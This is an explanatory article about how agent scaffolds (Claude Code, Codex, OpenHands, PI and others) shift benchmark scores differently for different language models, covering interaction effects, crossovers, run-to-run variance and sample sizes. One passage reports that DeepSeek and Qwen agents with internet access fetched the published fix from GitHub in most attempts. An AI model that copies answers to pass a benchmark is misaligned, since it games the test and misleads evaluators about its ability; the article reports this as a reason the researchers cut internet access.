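# How the same scaffold can help one language model and impair another

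## What is a scaffold, and how can it change a model's score?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and cannot open files or run programs. "It answers one prompt and stops," according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). A model that repairs software or browses the web therefore works inside a program called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, runs the tools it requests, returns the results, controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input, and ends the run. The model and scaffold together are called an agent.

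Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check on each outcome. The score is often the percentage of tasks solved, and people tend to attribute it to the model alone. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) showed early on why that is risky. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, on 300 bug reports from Python projects. The scores were low by today's standards, but they varied widely with the setup. The same model solved 2.67% of the bugs when it had to write the fix in one reply, from files that a search program had picked out. It solved 11% when it could type commands into an ordinary Linux shell, and 18% in a scaffold whose viewing, searching and editing commands the researchers had designed for language models.

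### One small task, step by step

Most scaffolds run a cycle that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought and then an action. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result, called the observation, to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next thought. Formally, the model chooses its action at step *t* from the context *c*<sub>t</sub> = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>), the sequence of all observations *o* and actions *a* so far. A thought counts as an action that changes nothing outside the context. The scaffold supplies every observation, and in most current systems it can also shorten the sequence, so it has a good deal of influence over what the model does next.

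Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the loop with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", which is a code file. In the first turn, Claude asks to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the code file and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all of them pass. The fourth turn is a short message with no tool request, which ends the loop. Each turn depended on settings that somebody had chosen for the scaffold, even though the model seems to have done everything.

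A scaffold's list of tools is in the model's context before the first turn, and its length varies a lot between scaffolds. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four scaffolds, plus two from the models' own developers. PI, the most minimal, offers four tools: read, write, edit and a shell for running commands. DeepSeek Harness offers 26. Extra tools don't always help, because each tool description takes up context and a badly designed tool can use up the budget. Yang and colleagues tried a search tool that showed its results one at a time. GPT-4 Turbo tended to page through every result, and it solved 12% of the tasks with that tool, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

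Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a command hangs, as the test command in the first turn might. Anthropic says its coding product, Claude Code, gives a command two minutes by default and up to ten if the model sets a longer limit. A command that overruns normally moves to the background, and the model is notified. PI's shell has no default limit. Li and colleagues found two runs in which this difference mattered. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to move some text in an image, and in both runs it started the image editor GIMP with a command that left the editor waiting for input indefinitely. The scaffold openJiuwen cut the command off after 300 seconds and returned a timeout. Kimi then identified that its script never told GIMP to quit, checked the image and passed. Under PI the call never returned, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output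 file. The PI run therefore doesn't show whether Kimi can recover from a hang, because Kimi had no opportunity to act after the command hung. The openJiuwen run also succeeded partly by luck, because the hung command had already written the image.

The edit in the third turn can fail too. Claude Code's edit tool replaces one exact string with another, so a single misplaced space makes the edit fail. The scaffold also determines what the model sees after a failure. SWE-agent ran a syntax checker on each edit, discarded invalid ones, and showed the model the error and the surrounding lines with a request to try again. OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, ends the run after repeated identical failing actions. This saves money on hopeless runs, but a model that tends to resend the same malformed call can lose a task that it might have finished under another scaffold.

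What stays in context matters in a task with hundreds of steps, but hardly at all in one with four turns. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can process in one call, and test logs fill it quickly. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex replaces a conversation that passes a certain length with a shorter list of items that represents it. Anthropic warns that such condensing can lose specific instructions from early in a conversation. SWE-agent used a cruder method, collapsing each observation older than the last five into a single line. When Yang and colleagues kept the full history instead, the score fell from 18% to 15%. Their model had a window of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), so the result may not apply to current models with windows of a million.

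Last, the scaffold can end the run early or keep it going. Otherwise, the run usually ends when the model sends a message without a tool request. A cap of two turns on the auth.ts task would have stopped Claude just before the edit, and a benchmark would have recorded a failure. OpenHands allows 500 steps, while PI, Codex and Claude Code set no turn limit by default. SWE-agent had a budget of $4 per task and submitted whatever edits existed when it ran out. openJiuwen asks the model to check all the requirements once more before finishing.

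Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, sort these responsibilities into six parts:

- an observation interface, which turns raw output into something the model can read
- a context manager
- a control loop, which includes retries and stopping rules
- an action interface, which turns the model's text into operations
- a store for files, logs and notes
- a layer for verification and governance, which covers tests, permissions and budgets

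The parts of a scaffold depend on each other. For instance, a time limit on commands belongs to the control side, but it helps only if the observation interface reports the timeout to the model.

### "Scaffold", "harness" and "evaluation harness"

Many papers say "harness" where others say "scaffold", but some authors distinguish the two. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that calls the model and handles its requests, though it notes that products like Claude Code use "harness" for the whole system. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a similar division between what developers assemble before a run and the software that executes it, but adds that the division does not hold in practice because the running software keeps rebuilding the prompt and the tool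 list. The distinction does not matter when comparing scores, so "scaffold" can cover both.

"Evaluation harness" is a more confusing term, because it can refer to just the software that hands out the questions and scores the answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the "agent harness (or scaffold)", the system that lets a model act. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, explains that the evaluation harness runs an outer loop, which goes from task to task and collects scores, while the agent harness runs an inner loop of reasoning, action and observation within one task. SWE-bench, the collection of software bugs from which Yang and colleagues took their 300 tasks, uses "harness" for its outer loop. A paper that reports a change of harness may therefore have changed either the grading or what the model had to work with, and readers have to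 check which.

### Four kinds of protocol

A benchmark result also depends on the protocol, meaning the scaffold, budget and scoring that are fixed for the test. Four kinds of scaffold come up repeatedly in comparisons.

In a one-shot protocol, the model receives the whole problem and replies once. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats this as a special case of an agent with a single model call and no external action. On the auth.ts task, the model would get the files and have to write the fix without running a test.

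In step-by-step interaction, known as the ReAct loop, the model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. This lets it correct itself but also gives it more chances to go wrong. Yao and colleagues compared the loop with reasoning alone on PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Letting the model search Wikipedia between thoughts raised its accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9% on Fever, a fact-checking test, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages. Two smaller versions of PaLM did worse with the loop than with any of the other prompts.

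A protocol with a separate planning stage makes the model produce a plan before it carries anything out. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes one version, Plan mode, in which Claude explores a project and proposes a plan without editing the source files. A model can also plan inside an ordinary loop, but there the scaffold leaves whether and when to plan up to the model. For example, a ReAct thought can contain a plan, and Codex has a built-in tool for updating a plan.

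The last kind is the full product scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex. It contains the loop and adds permission rules, automatic summaries, background commands and, in Claude Code, subagents, which are helper agents with their own contexts. When a model's developer builds the product, it is that model's native scaffold. Products are worth testing because people actually use them, but comparing two products is a poor way to find what causes a difference in scores, because they differ in dozens of settings at once. Li and colleagues concede that their own comparison does not isolate the effect of any single component.

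### Main effects, interaction effects and crossovers

Suppose two models each take the same test in two scaffolds, with these invented scores:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| Average | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

A main effect is the difference that one factor makes on average over the other. Model A averages 5 points more than model B, so the main effect of the model is 5 points. The two scaffolds average the same, so the main effect of the scaffold is zero. Moving from scaffold X to scaffold Y still changes both models' scores, adding 10 points to A's and taking 10 from B's, but these changes cancel out in the average.

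The interaction effect measures this as the difference between the two changes: (60 − 50) − (45 − 55) = 20 points. The gap between the models also shifts by 20 points, from B leading by 5 with scaffold X to A leading by 15 with scaffold Y.

A second way to measure the interaction gives a smaller figure for the same table. It splits each score into the overall average, a model effect, a scaffold effect and a remainder. For model A in scaffold Y, the first three add up to 52.5 + 2.5 + 0 = 55. The actual score is 60, so the remaining 5 points come from the pairing. Each of the four scores is 5 points above or below its prediction, and the 20 is the sum of those differences, ignoring sign. Two papers can therefore report the same result as an interaction of 5 or of 20, so anyone comparing them first has to check which measure each one uses.

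Now suppose scaffold Y had added 10 points to both models. A would score 60 and B would score 65, so B would lead by 5, as it did in X. An equal gain doesn't change the differences between models, and the ranking depends only on those differences. If all scaffold effects were like this, a leaderboard could use any scaffold and still rank the models correctly, even if the scores were too low or too high.

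Unequal gains do not always change which model is ahead either. If Y added 10 points to A and 6 to B, the interaction would be 4 points and B would still be ahead, 61 to 60. If Y added 10 to A and only 2 to B, A would be ahead, 60 to 57, even though the change had helped both. "Crossover" can mean that kind of reversal, or a change that helps one model and hurts the other, whether or not their order changes. The table above shows both. A reversal is a problem for anyone choosing between models, while opposite effects are a problem for a team that wants one scaffold to serve several models. Real swings can be larger than the invented one. Li and colleagues measured a 38-point shift in the gap between a Claude model and a GPT model between OpenHands and PI.

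## Can one scaffold raise one model's score and lower another's?

Yes, and the effects can be large enough to change which model scores higher. The 38-point shift between a Claude and a GPT model comes from an experiment Li and colleagues designed to look for such effects. They ran five models in each of four scaffolds that accept any model: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and three from Chinese companies, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested each of the 20 pairings on three benchmarks. They also ran Claude and GPT in their native scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. Counting each pairing on each benchmark separately, they tested 66 configurations.

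Li and colleagues used 120 general terminal tasks from TUA-Bench, including the image edit that hung under PI, and 99 tasks from professional work from ALE-CLI. They also used the 63 hard command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 that don't need an H100, an expensive AI processor. TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI give partial credit, while Terminal-Bench scores each task as pass or fail. Every scaffold requested high reasoning effort and kept nearly all its default settings.

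### Claude and GPT change places

On Terminal-Bench, Claude solved more tasks than GPT in OpenHands and fewer in the other three scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

The move from OpenHands to PI is a crossover in both senses, since it lowered Claude's solved tasks from 36 to 19 and raised GPT's from 31 to 38, reversing their order. It also raised Claude's cost per task from $13 to about $20, while GPT's fell from $5.40 to $4.66.

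Moving from OpenHands to PI also lowered Claude's score and raised GPT's on the other two benchmarks, though the changes were smaller. On TUA-Bench, Claude lost 7.0 points and GPT gained 4.4, so GPT again overtook Claude. On ALE-CLI, Claude lost 2.9 points and GPT gained 4.6, but GPT was already slightly ahead in OpenHands, so the ranking did not change. This agreement matters more than the size of the Terminal-Bench swing, because a quirk of Terminal-Bench's 63 tasks would be unlikely to appear in two other task sets. The remaining models also responded differently from one another. GLM-5.3 did worse in PI than in OpenHands on all three benchmarks. Kimi gained more than 8 points on two and stayed level on Terminal-Bench, while DeepSeek improved on two and declined on one.

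OpenHands also suited Claude better than GPT in two comparisons that used earlier models. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the engineering work behind language models, such as filtering training data and checking code repairs. Among the four scaffolds that accept any model, OpenHands ranked second with Claude Opus 4.8 and last with GPT-5.6 Sol. A scaffold called A-Evolve ranked first with GPT and third with Claude. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude led by 0.018 in OpenHands and GPT led by 0.079 in A-Evolve, so the reversal is much smaller than the one on Terminal-Bench. One of the four scaffolds was the researchers' own, and software faults in a scaffold caused some of the zeros in the full results.

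*OS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on moving code from one operating system to another. On its 91 Linux tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best in OpenHands, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best in Claude Code. Some of the differences are small, but Opus solved 24 tasks in OpenHands and 18 in Claude Code, a scaffold from Opus's own developer.

The main weakness of Li and colleagues' study is that it counts each task once and does not measure how much a score changes when the same configuration runs again. One Terminal-Bench task is worth 1.6 points, so Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, while GPT's lead in PI is 19. The label "high" can also mean a different thinking budget in each scaffold. Some failures also had little to do with the model's work. Model provider errors cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI, and the researchers scored these runs as failures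 because they consider handling such errors part of the scaffold's job.

### A pairing that held on three benchmarks

If a scaffold simply suited a model, its advantage should survive a change of task. It mostly didn't. This is where each model scored highest in Li and colleagues' experiment:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
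| TUA-Bench | openJiuwen | openJiuwen | openJiuwen | Claude Code |
| ALE-CLI | openJiuwen | OpenHands | PI | Claude Code |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | openJiuwen | DeepSeek Harness | PI | OpenHands |

Kimi was the exception. In openJiuwen it scored 64.4% on TUA-Bench, 54.9% on ALE-CLI and 28.6% on Terminal-Bench, which was 5.6, 6.9 and 11.1 points higher than in its next best scaffold. Leads of 3.1, 3.9 and 6.4 points remained after the researchers removed the three most favorable tasks from each benchmark, so a few tasks do not fully account for them. On TUA-Bench, Kimi scored higher in openJiuwen than in the runner-up, PI, on 22 tasks and lower on 13, with 85 ties. On Terminal-Bench, it scored higher than in the runner-up, DeepSeek Harness, on 8 tasks and lower on 1.

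The advantage still varied by subject. Within ALE-CLI, openJiuwen beat PI by 24.8 points on 19 life-science tasks but lost to it by 2.3 points on 18 tasks in computing and mathematics.

Li and colleagues assembled the coding agent they paired with Kimi from parts of openJiuwen, a framework for building agents, because it has no official program for running these benchmarks. On TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench, they added a notice of how much time was left. The notice may have helped there, but it can't explain Kimi's lead on ALE-CLI, where the agent ran without it.

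### Measuring the interaction across ten models

A single number describes the interaction between two models and two scaffolds, but a larger grid needs a number for every pairing of model and scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a grid, with seven scaffolds and ten models on 274 general tasks. It also includes 26 multimodal tasks, which involve images or other non-text material, for the seven models that can handle them. The 300 tasks imitate ordinary computer work, such as updating business records, repairing software or recovering a half-finished process.

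A program grades the files and records that the agent leaves behind, without help from a language model. Each task has three to seven parts with fixed weights, and its score is

*Q* = *g* × (*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …),

where *x*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if part *j* passes every check and 0 otherwise, and the weights *w*<sub>j</sub> add up to 1. The factor *g* is normally 1, but it drops to 0 if the agent does something forbidden, such as disclosing sensitive data. In one example, an agent cleans a set of sales data correctly but leaves the report incomplete. The report is worth 0.21, so the agent gets 0.79.

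The choice of scaffold mattered for individual models, even though five of the seven scaffolds had nearly the same average score across all models and tasks, between 65.3 and 66.3 out of 100. On the general tasks, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, and six of the seven scaffolds were the best choice for at least one model. For instance, Kimi K3 scored 60.0 in Claude Code and 69.5 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 69.5 in Claude Code and 66.9 in OpenCode, so it was 9.5 points ahead of Kimi in the first scaffold and 2.6 points behind in the second.

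Yao and colleagues calculate an interaction residual for each pairing, the same kind of remainder that came to 5 points in the invented two-by-two table:

*I*<sub>mh</sub> = *Q*<sub>mh</sub> − *Q*<sub>m·</sub> − *Q*<sub>·h</sub> + *Q*<sub>··</sub>

Here *Q*<sub>mh</sub> is the mean score of model *m* in scaffold *h*, *Q*<sub>m·</sub> is the model's mean over all scaffolds, *Q*<sub>·h</sub> is the scaffold's mean over all models, and *Q*<sub>··</sub> is the mean over all models and scaffolds. The formula adds *Q*<sub>··</sub> back because subtracting both the model's mean and the scaffold's mean removes the overall level twice.

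Kimi K3 scored 60.01 in Claude Code. Kimi averages 66.03 across scaffolds, Claude Code averages 65.89 across models, and the whole grid averages 64.95. If model and scaffold did not interact, Kimi would score 66.03 + 65.89 − 64.95 = 66.97 in Claude Code. Its actual score is lower, with a residual of −6.95 when calculated from unrounded averages.

On Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench grid of five models and four scaffolds, the same formula gives +15.5 points for Claude in OpenHands, +10.0 for GPT in PI and +8.5 for Kimi in openJiuwen. The interactions in this grid are larger than nearly all of those in Harness-Bench, but its pass-or-fail scores on 63 tasks are also noisier than Harness-Bench's partial-credit scores on 274.

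A residual depends on which other models are in the comparison. In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from Alibaba, scored between 58.3 and 65.1 in five scaffolds, but 34.3 in Nanobot and 25.9 in Goose, where its residual is about −24 points. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash both had their best general-task scores in Goose, so it was not a bad scaffold in general. But Qwen's low score there lowers Goose's average, which makes every other model look as if it fits Goose unusually well. When Yao and colleagues left Qwen out, the residual of GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose fell from +4.62 to +1.92. Kimi's residual in Claude Code changed much less, to −6.06.

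Yao and colleagues also measured how sensitive each model is to its scaffold, using the standard deviation of its mean scores across the seven scaffolds. This ranged from 1.4 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 14.6 for Qwen. Models with higher averages tended to vary less, with a rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because a very low score in one scaffold both lowers a model's average and raises its standard deviation. Qwen averages 52.8 over all seven scaffolds but 61.9 over the five in which it worked normally.

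The link also disappears when a task counts only if every part passed. By that measure, the correlation between a model's average score and its sensitivity to the scaffold was +0.16. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average of the ten models, yet it fully completed 23% of the general tasks in Claude Code and 32% in Hermes, an open-source agent.

Multimodal tasks produced the widest gaps. Kimi K3 scored 72.7 in OpenClaw and 28.1 in Codex. Moving from Claude Code to Codex lowered Kimi's score by 32.8 points and raised GPT-5.6 Terra's by 12.5. But there were only 26 tasks, each worth almost 4 points, so the exact figures are unreliable.

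A model can also get nearly the same average score in two scaffolds while solving different tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores in Codex and OpenCode differed by only 0.6 points, but it earned full credit in both on 49 tasks, only in Codex on 25, and only in OpenCode on 31. *Pairing Matters* (2026) describes a similar pattern for smaller coding models in six scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 tasks in at least one scaffold but only 5 in all six, while GLM-4.7-F solved 62 in at least one and 15 in all six. Some of this variation would occur even if a model repeated the tasks in a single scaffold. Yao and colleagues ran each Harness-Bench task only once per model-scaffold pairing, so their results can't separate that variation from the scaffold's effect.

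### The direction can depend on the field

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Code and Codex on scientific work. Its 98 tasks, selected from 647 candidates, come from published experiments or researchers' own projects. An agent gets the data and a description of the problem, and has to decide how to analyze the data. The team tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with four models run in both scaffolds. None of the four comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither scaffold was native to any of them.

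The table shows each model's score in Claude Code minus its score in Codex, in points out of 100:

| Model | All tasks | Biology | Chemistry and materials | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +14.1 | +9.2 | +19.8 | +14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | +6.6 | +4.6 | +9.5 | +5.4 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | −5.6 | −5.1 | −10.6 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −15.5 | −15.3 | −15.0 | −18.1 |

Of the four models, two did better in Claude Code and two in Codex, and their ranking changed. GLM-5.3-Flash nearly tied with Kimi for first in Claude Code but came last in Codex. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 25 points below GLM in Claude Code and 5 points above it in Codex.

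Three of the models each scored higher with one scaffold in every field. ByteDance's Seed2.1 Pro did better in Codex on biology and on chemistry and materials, but better in Claude Code on physics. That reversal is the least secure result in the table, because it rests on a fraction of 98 tasks with little repetition. Grading adds some uncertainty too, because the grader was Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same combination that placed first among the 13. It used expert-written rubrics and did not know which model had produced the work.

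The kind of task mattered in Harness-Bench too. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 16.0 points higher in OpenCode than in Goose on 71 tasks that require recovering from errors, but the difference was 3.3 points on the other 203. GLM-5.3-Flash did slightly better in Goose on the recovery tasks and slightly better in OpenCode on the rest.

The two studies show that a result from one benchmark may not hold on another. On SciWorkBench, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex. On Harness-Bench, it scored 1.5 points higher in Claude Code on the general tasks but 18.3 points higher in Codex on the multimodal ones. Kimi K3 scored higher in Claude Code than in Codex on SciWorkBench and on Harness-Bench's multimodal tasks, but 5.1 points lower on the general ones. The studies used different settings as well as different tasks, so the tasks may not fully explain these differences.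 Still, the residual of −6.95 doesn't show that Kimi K3 does badly in Claude Code in general.

### Native scaffolds have a mixed record

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the native scaffold gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks and GPT its highest score on none, even though a developer can train a model and build a scaffold to work together. Claude Code beat the best alternative scaffold for Claude by 3.5 points on TUA-Bench and 1.1 on ALE-CLI, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 on Terminal-Bench. Codex trailed the best alternative scaffold for GPT by 2.7, 2.2 and 4.8 points on the three benchmarks.

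On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, Codex ranked sixth of the seven scaffolds with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra and fifth with OpenAI's Luna, but both DeepSeek models got their best scores with it. On the multimodal tasks, Codex ranked first with Sol and Terra and second with Luna.

A company's scaffold is sometimes the best one for other companies' models but not for its own. *PatentAgentBench* (2026), which tests professional patent work, found that Anthropic's Claude Code was the best of four scaffolds for five non-Anthropic models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, while Anthropic's Opus did best in Hermes.

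Recent models show the same mixture. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests everyday tasks in five scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra in PI and Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes shared the top score of 65.3%, and neither model was in its native scaffold. Claude Code moved scores further from the models' own averages than any other scaffold, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points against 1.4 for OpenClaw. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scored 8.2 points below its average in Claude Code. *ShellBench* subtracts only the model's average, so these figures combine any general weakness of Claude Code with the effect of particular pairings. They therefore aren't comparable with the residuals in Harness-Bench.

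*RefCraft* (2026) asks agents to build websites from visual references. On a sample of 32 tasks, GPT-6 Astra did best in its native scaffold, scoring 53.0 in Codex, 51.3 in Claude Code and 49.2 in OpenCode. Moving from Claude Code to Codex raised GPT's score by 1.7 points but lowered Kimi K3's by 6.3, from 49.4 to 43.1. GPT still scored higher than Kimi K3 in all three scaffolds.

### Where the order held, and where repeated runs still reversed it

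Some comparisons found little evidence that scaffolds affect models differently. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organize scattered information. Its scaffolds had average effects between −0.7 and +0.6 points, while the models' average scores spanned 27 points. Seven of nine models varied by at most 2.3 points across scaffolds, and the most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, varied by 5.3. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave 36 AI research and development tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code, with three runs per task. The models ranked in the same order in Claude Code, in their native scaffolds and in OpenCode. This is weaker evidence against crossovers than the small effects in *InfoOrgBench*, because three models that are far enough apart can keep their order even if a scaffold affects each one differently.

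*OfficePrism* (2026) falls in between. It tested ten models in five scaffolds on tasks from business departments, under two test conditions. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 8.6 points, and the gaps ranged from 3.5 to 15.4.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that crossovers persist when tasks are repeated. It ran every task four times in each of four scaffolds. On 45 software bugs from SWE-bench, MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, averaged 30.6% in Codex and 62.8% in OpenCode. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 36.1% in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, so it led MiniMax in Codex but was far behind in OpenCode. Nearly all of the reversal comes from MiniMax's gain, since DeepSeek lost only 3.9 points.

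On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over very long inputs, the same two models swapped ranks even though both scores rose. Moving from OpenCode to Codex raised DeepSeek from 31.0% to 50.7% and MiniMax from 21.0% to 87.0%. All four models in the study did best in Codex on this benchmark, so it would have been an easy choice of scaffold for such work.

Zhang and colleagues also found a drop similar to Kimi K3's in Codex on the multimodal tasks of Harness-Bench. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day office work that includes images, the earlier Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode and 12.0 in Codex. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored about the same in both, with 63.6 in OpenCode and 61.2 in Codex. Kimi K2.7 therefore led Qwen by 7 points in OpenCode but trailed it by 49 in Codex.

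These large gaps are hard to dismiss because each task was run four times, but most of the smaller differences in this literature come from single runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) repeated its comparison of three coding scaffolds, and the largest difference in the first round did not appear in the second.

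## How much of the difference is chance?

A language model rarely takes exactly the same steps twice, so an agent's score can vary between runs of the same test. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by running three open models in two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a screened selection of SWE-bench bugs. They ran each setup ten times, and the best and worst scores for the same setup were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Chance alone could therefore produce the gains of 2 or 3 points that many papers report from a single run.

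Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token, did not remove the variation. In one example, Qwen3-32B worked twice on the same bug in Django, a web framework. The outputs matched for 93 tokens, then the first run continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in one file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

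### Reruns as a yardstick

Most scaffold comparisons don't rerun the same scaffold as a control. Liu and Han designed *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026) around such reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers only a shell and never shortens the history. They also reran every model with nothing changed, five of them in all three scaffolds. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which annotators expected to take a programmer more than an hour, and four also attempted 447 of the other tasks. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts.

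The main measure is the flip rate, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median flip rate was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of scaffold and 26% for a change of model. Scaffolds also did not consistently win the same tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of two scaffolds passed a given task in each round. The same scaffold passed both times in 5 of them, and the passing scaffold changed in 7.

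Equal flip rates don't prove that a scaffold has no effect, because flips can cancel or add up. Suppose a change of scaffold flips 6 of 45 outcomes. If three tasks start passing and three start failing, the score stays the same, but if all six go the same way, it moves by 13 points. The score differences therefore matter as well. This table shows OpenCode's lead over the other two scaffolds on the 45 hardest tasks, in points, averaged over all runs:

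| Model | Over Claude Code | Over mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +1.1 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −8.9 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −5.6 | −2.2 |
| HY4-Preview | −2.2 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +7.8 | +14.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +3.7 | +2.2 |
| Average | −1.5 | −1.1 |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.4 points on average. All three averages are compatible with zero.

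The larger task set gives stronger evidence because it can rule out large differences rather than merely fail to find them. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on a single model, the 90% interval excluded any difference larger than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sends the most text with every call and mini-SWE-agent the least, so the extra text helped very little on average.

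A single run can mislead even with 445 scored tasks. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In its second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. The same model also ran twice on 150 data-analysis tasks, where Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the other.

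### How many tasks a comparison needs

When a model attempts the same tasks with two scaffolds, only the tasks it solves with one but not the other can show which scaffold is better. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of these disagreements would be like a coin toss. The probability that *k* disagreements all favor the same scaffold would be 2 × (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. A comparison therefore needs at least six disagreements to get below the usual 5% threshold, even if they all favor the same scaffold.

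Two runs on 45 tasks have different outcomes on only about six. Liu and Han calculate that, at this rate, a test on 45 tasks detects a real difference of 12.9 points only half the time, and no difference has the 80% chance of detection that researchers usually aim for. A test on 447 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.2 points.

Repeating the tasks also helps. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that on SWE-bench Verified, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 2 runs of each agent, a 2-point gain takes 9, and a 1-point gain takes 36. But repetition only reduces the noise between runs, so it can't show whether a different set of tasks would give the same answer.

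### OpenCode's two opposite results

*What Does a Harness Buy?* reports small average differences between scaffolds, but two pairings of model and scaffold stand out. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, OpenCode solved 70.1% of the tasks, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

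OpenCode's deficit with Qwen is the better supported of the two. It is larger than the 5 points that the task set can reliably detect, and it has a plausible cause. OpenCode limits each model response to about 32,000 tokens and does not ask the model to continue after a cutoff. These cutoffs ended 34 Qwen attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code also cut off Qwen's responses, in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit. Liu and Han then quadrupled OpenCode's limit and ran 73 affected tasks twice each. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but could still be chance (*p* = 0.076).

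The lead with DeepSeek is less secure. It appeared in both runs, but it is the largest of 21 differences on a set of only 45 tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 26 points. On the larger set, the same model's scores in the same two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. The case for an interaction does not depend on that lead, because on the larger set OpenCode's differences from each of the other scaffolds varied across the four models by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.002 against Claude Code and below 0.001 against mini-SWE-agent).

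### Other comparisons with small average differences

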